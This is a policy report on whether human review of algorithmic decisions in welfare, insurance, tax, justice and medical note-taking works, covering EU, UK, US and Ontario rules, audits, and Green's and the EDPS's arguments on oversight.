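| Kennedy files | Anyone who read the published files | The Washington Post's reporting | Soon after publication |

The mistakes that came to light fastest were obvious to anyone who looked at a résumé or a published page. These are only a handful of cases, though, and they differ in other ways too. ICE had good reason to retrain its officers, while an insurer that admits to wrongful denials may have to pay for them. In both insurance cases, the companies also deny that there was a failure, and the patients' lawyers have as much interest in blaming the software as the companies have in crediting their doctors.

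The insurance cases also suggest that a right to challenge a decision isn't enough if few people use it. Patients could appeal denials, but most did not, so the insurers had little reason to recheck the undisputed ones. An insurer could estimate how many of those were wrong by having independent doctors review a random sample with the full medical notes.

In the Dutch case, the information needed to recognise the mistake was split between people who could not combine it. The officials who maintained the model could see that it used nationality, but they did not deal with the families. The caseworkers had the families' files, but not the reasons for the scores. The parents knew that their claims were honest, but the office would not tell them what it thought was wrong. Any parent with a valid residence permit could have challenged the nationality indicator if the letter asking for documents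 had mentioned it.

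## What the law requires and what organisations report doing

People at the Dutch benefits office checked the applications that its risk model selected, but they couldn't see why the model had selected each one. Whether such a check satisfies the law depends on the country and the kind of decision. These are the main rules.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that automate significant decisions about people | In force since May 2018; changes under negotiation |
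| Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act | Developers and users of "high-risk" AI | Passed, but not applicable until December 2027 at the earliest |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Organisations covered by UK data protection law | Rules on automated decisions in force since February 2026 |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI | In force; agencies had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place |
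| California's Senate Bill 1120 | Health insurers that California regulates | In force since January 2025 |

### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

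A decision still falls under Article 22 if an employee just clicks "approve" on everything. Under guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and she asked the bureau to explain it. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weightings secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, applicants would have been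 left without an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to.

This matters for ranking tools because the people who act on a score often work for a different organisation from the people who produce it. If a European council buys a risk score from an outside supplier and closes every referral that scores below 5 after a glance, a court could well treat the score as the decision. It is less clear how a court would treat a score that only moves someone down a waiting list.

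The test also depends on how heavily people rely on a score. The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would probably not count as "drawing strongly" on the biased tool, although it still made them more likely to choose men.

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025. An early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council announced its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament still had no position four days later, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Article 22 applies as it stands until the Council and Parliament agree on a text.

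### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the 2025 Act replaced Article 22 with looser rules. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations can make most significant decisions this way, provided they tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as a person's health, ethnicity or religion.

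The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. An organisation has to consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through *profiling*, which is the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. A child-protection score is clearly profiling. A summary of an asylum interview probably isn't, because it condenses what the applicant said without predicting anything about her. This part of the test therefore does little to identify a caseworker who relies too much on the summary.

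Under both British and EU data protection rules, the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision apply when no person was meaningfully involved in making it. This gives organisations an incentive to point to a human reviewer, because doing so lets them avoid those duties. Someone refused by an openly automated system may therefore find it easier to use these rights than someone whose caseworker barely looked at her file. She may still have rights under other law, such as the duty of fairness that the legal opinion on the Home Office's asylum tools relied on. But to use the data protection rules, she would first have to show that the human check was a sham, and the evidence for that is in the organisation's own logs.

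### Oversight duties in the AI Act

The AI Act avoids this problem because its oversight duties still apply when a person makes the final decision. They cover high-risk systems, which include many tools for recruitment, credit, public benefits, policing and asylum. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, notice malfunctions, interpret output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

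These articles concern what a reviewer is able to do, and neither specifically requires anyone to measure how many errors the reviewer catches. Knowing about automation bias does little to help a supervisor who has nothing to check a score against. The most concrete requirement is for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although some policing, migration and asylum work is exempt.

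These duties may not apply to a review tool, because the Act exempts systems that only do preparatory work and pose no significant risk, unless they profile people. A developer could argue that summarising an asylum interview only prepares for the caseworker's decision. That argument looks weak if the summary can leave out three weeks in custody, because the omission could change the outcome. The Act does not cover the Home Office's tool in any case, because the UK is no longer in the EU.

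The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law postponed them when it came into force a week before that date. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. The later date covers AI in medical devices, among other products.

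### Federal agencies and Californian insurers

The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It classifies AI as high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test a high-impact tool and assess its impact before they use it. They must then monitor it, train the staff who operate it, provide suitable human oversight and offer the people affected a way to appeal. An agency that can't comply must stop using the tool, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

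"Principal basis" raises much the same difficulty as "draws strongly". An agency that considers a risk score one factor among several may conclude that the tool isn't high-impact, even if staff rarely depart from the score.

California's law is narrower but requires more of the reviewer. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. A physician or another qualified health professional must decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A doctor who saw only a procedure, a diagnosis code and the insurer's policy could not meet this standard.

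The law sets no minimum time for the review, so a regulator would need records of what the doctor opened, and for how long, to tell whether she had considered the case. The law also has limited reach, because federal law largely governs health plans that employers fund themselves and Medicare Advantage, the programme in which UnitedHealth's subsidiary uses nH Predict.

### Reported supervision in British public bodies

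It is difficult to tell how well organisations supervise their tools, because most of the available information is their own description. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), the broadest British survey of this kind, is a Cambridge review of 45 AI tools in or close to the UK justice system. Developers or users described a human review of the output for 17 tools and no such review for 10. For the other 18, the public information was unclear.

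These descriptions show how people intended the tools to work, and Sargeant warns against treating them as evidence of what staff do. The lack of human review in 10 of the tools doesn't necessarily break any rule. Sixteen of the 45 tools deal directly with the public, mostly by giving legal information or helping with forms, and a lawyer can't approve every answer a chatbot gives.

Sargeant found public evaluations of only seven of the 45 tools. Another 37 had none, and one had an evaluation in progress. Even among the 27 tools already in live use, 22 had no public evaluation. Some organisations may have tested their tools privately. Of the seven published evaluations, three were by government bodies assessing government tools, one was commissioned by a vendor, and only three were by academics.

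In October 2024, Chen sent freedom of information requests about redaction to 44 public authorities, and 30 replied. Only one was using AI, and it was still introducing software that suggests redactions for staff to review. These 30 replies, all more than two years old, are weak evidence of how common such tools are now.

Fifteen of the 30 authorities had no formal redaction policy, so their reviewers would have no written standard for deciding whether the software had hidden too much or too little. That proportion is misleading for the public sector as a whole because 13 of the 15 were universities. Among the hospitals, ambulance services and government bodies that answered, only two of 13 lacked a policy. The government figures are especially weak because six of the ten government bodies gave no usable answer.

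Only six of the 30 authorities reported any training in redaction, seven said they had none, and the rest held no information about it. An authority could still have a careful, experienced team that learned on the job and never wrote anything down. Missing records make good supervision harder to demonstrate and to pass on to new staff, but they don't measure how many mistakes a team misses.

### Ontario's medical note tools

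Auditors can check such descriptions against test results and internal records. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province chose "AI scribes", which listen to a medical consultation and write the notes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 suppliers. Before that, it gave each of them the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes.

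All 20 tools made mistakes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of their two notes, and six did so in both, so about 23 of the 40 notes had this kind of gap.

Supply Ontario approved the tools anyway because accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points (4%) in its scoring, while a supplier's presence in Ontario counted for 159. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a tool could get zero for it and still reach the pass mark of 371. Suppliers also had to describe how they controlled bias but didn't have to submit any test results, although the auditor notes that a scribe might misunderstand patients with some accents.

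The province relied on doctors to catch these mistakes. OntarioMD, a medical technology body, issued guidelines on reviewing the notes, but the software did not require doctors to confirm that they had reviewed them. Doctors are well placed to notice a wrong drug because they prescribed the right one, but an omission is harder to catch at the end of a long clinic, when they may no longer remember what a patient said about sleeping badly.

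The auditor recommended that the software make doctors confirm their review, and Supply Ontario agreed to look into whether this was feasible. A compulsory tick box would show who had accepted responsibility for a note, but doctors can tick it without reading the note. Recording how often each doctor changes the notes would be more informative because, judging by the tests, a doctor who has accepted hundreds of notes without correction has probably missed something.

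Two recordings are far too few to estimate how often any one tool makes mistakes. The suppliers also produced the notes on their own premises, so they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result. If they did, the tools would do worse in real consultations. The audit didn't examine how many mistakes doctors corrected in practice.

### The US tax authority's inventory

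US agencies have to keep an inventory of their AI tools, partly to identify the high-impact ones and apply the safeguards to them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In June 2025 the inventory listed 126 uses of AI, including 65 sensitive or research projects that the IRS didn't have to report publicly.

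GAO found at least one problem with the information in each of 62 entries. More than a quarter of the entries didn't state what benefit the IRS expected, and nearly a tenth omitted details such as whether the tool was in operation. One entry covered a model for choosing tax returns to audit that three parts of the agency were using for different purposes. Listing several uses in one entry makes it harder to notice when a tool is being used on a group of taxpayers it wasn't tested on.

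Some tools weren't in the inventory at all. The criminal investigation unit left out several that gather online information to help build cases against people. Its officials said the reporting rules had been unclear and that they planned to add seven more entries. The IRS also left out the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, because officials didn't know the service involved AI.

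Staff cuts made this worse. The IRS team that oversees AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff in 2025 and suspended its quality checks on the entries. In March 2025 the agency also suspended central reviews of individual tools while it waited for new federal guidance. A February 2026 policy restored expert review for high-impact uses.

Even a complete inventory would reveal little about how well officials supervise AI tools. In most of the IRS's tools for detecting fraud and unpaid tax, the AI produces a score or recommendation and an official decides whether to investigate. An inventory entry could describe this process accurately without showing how often officials disagree with the tool, whether they are right to disagree, or what happens to the returns it never recommends.

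### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green argues that the problem lies in the oversight rules themselves, not just in how they are enforced. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that staff are free to disagree with the tool, and others require that human involvement be meaningful. All of them assume that people can recognise and correct a tool's mistakes.

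Green argues that experiments mostly contradict this assumption. People struggle to judge how accurate a tool is, they often override it when it is right, and explanations don't reliably help. An oversight rule then fails to protect people and also does harm. It lets an agency adopt a tool that would be unacceptable on its own, because a person is supposedly there to catch the errors. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame, even though senior officials and the supplier chose the tool.

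Green would therefore put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting a tool, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and a democratically accountable body would have to approve it.

Supply Ontario had recordings of two simulated consultations and a set of faulty notes. It could have shown doctors the recordings, given them the notes to check, and counted how many of the wrong drugs and missing details they corrected. In a few days, the province would have learned whether doctors' review, its main safeguard, worked before thousands of patients depended on it.

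People can sometimes oversee these tools, so the claim that they can't is too strong as a general rule. Allegheny County's screeners, for example, still investigated many families whose displayed scores were wrongly low. But results vary so much that it is still sensible to require evidence about the particular tool and the people who will check it, as Green proposes.

Delay is a better objection to testing tools before adoption. The Colorado trial took 16 months, and if a tool does protect children, making every county wait that long would also cause harm. The results can also go out of date. In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the score's small effects faded over time, and a reviewer who catches most planted errors in her first week may catch far fewer after a year. An agency could deal with both problems by starting with a short test and a limited rollout, then repeating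 the test while the tool is in use.

### Accountability, context and a hearing

*Better Together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), a legal article unrelated to the Colorado trial of the same name, gives two reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. The first is accountability. Somebody has to answer for the decision, because software can't compensate a victim or be deterred by punishment. The second is empathy, which lets a decision-maker take account of circumstances that a general rule ignores. In the article's example, a teacher talks to a failing pupil, learns that the child is caring for siblings at home, and extends a deadline instead of recording a low mark.

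The right to be heard is a related reason. A parent whom the Dutch tax office suspected of fraud needed someone to explain the problem and listen to their answer. A more accurate model would have put fewer parents in that position, but it wouldn't have given the rest a hearing.

These are good reasons to keep people in decisions about asylum, benefits or children, even where a tool makes fewer mistakes than they do. They don't answer Green's main complaint, because an official who listens well may still be bad at finding errors in a risk score. An agency that wants officials to listen and to find errors needs to arrange and test the two separately. To listen, the official also has to meet the person or read what they have written, which signing off a queue of recommendations doesn't involve.

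It can also be unfair to hold reviewers accountable for mistakes they never had a realistic chance of preventing. The EDPS warns against using overseers as scapegoats and recommends investigating the system's design and the workload before blaming the overseer. Corrêa and colleagues concede that the AI Act only partly achieves the aims they describe. They criticise how it divides oversight duties between developers and users, and its lack of provisions on how organisations should arrange the work.

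### Conditions for effective oversight

The EDPS adopts four conditions from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They are practical rather than legal, and the EDPS says it isn't interpreting the law.

Reviewers must have a way to intervene, such as a button that changes the output before it takes effect. They also need enough information to judge the output, which a child-protection team looking at a low score may not have.

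A human supervisor has to be able to disagree with the tool in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups to decide how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

Finally, the reviewer needs what the EDPS calls "fitting intentions", meaning that she is trying to prevent harm. Employers influence these intentions through the targets they set. Australia's Robodebt scheme issued automated demands for supposedly overpaid benefits from 2016 to 2019, and many staff processed debt notices without a proper review because managers rewarded volume.

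An organisation can meet all four conditions and still have reviewers who miss many errors. A well-informed, conscientious caseworker with full authority may overlook a wrong date because the previous 50 summaries were correct. The EDPS suggests countering this with occasional tests during ordinary work. Airport security does something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then immediately tells the screener whether she spotted them.

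The EDPS also recommends regular outside audits of the reviewers. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That rate justifies a closer look but doesn't by itself prove automation bias.

The EDPS recommends that organisations presume a system is deciding by itself when staff rely heavily on its recommendations, and design the safeguards accordingly. It also rejects using human oversight to justify deploying a defective tool, a position close to Green's. It discusses a proposal that institutions publish the results of tests of their human oversight. The UK justice system would have little to publish so far, because Sargeant found no evaluation of a deployed tool there that examined whether the oversight worked.
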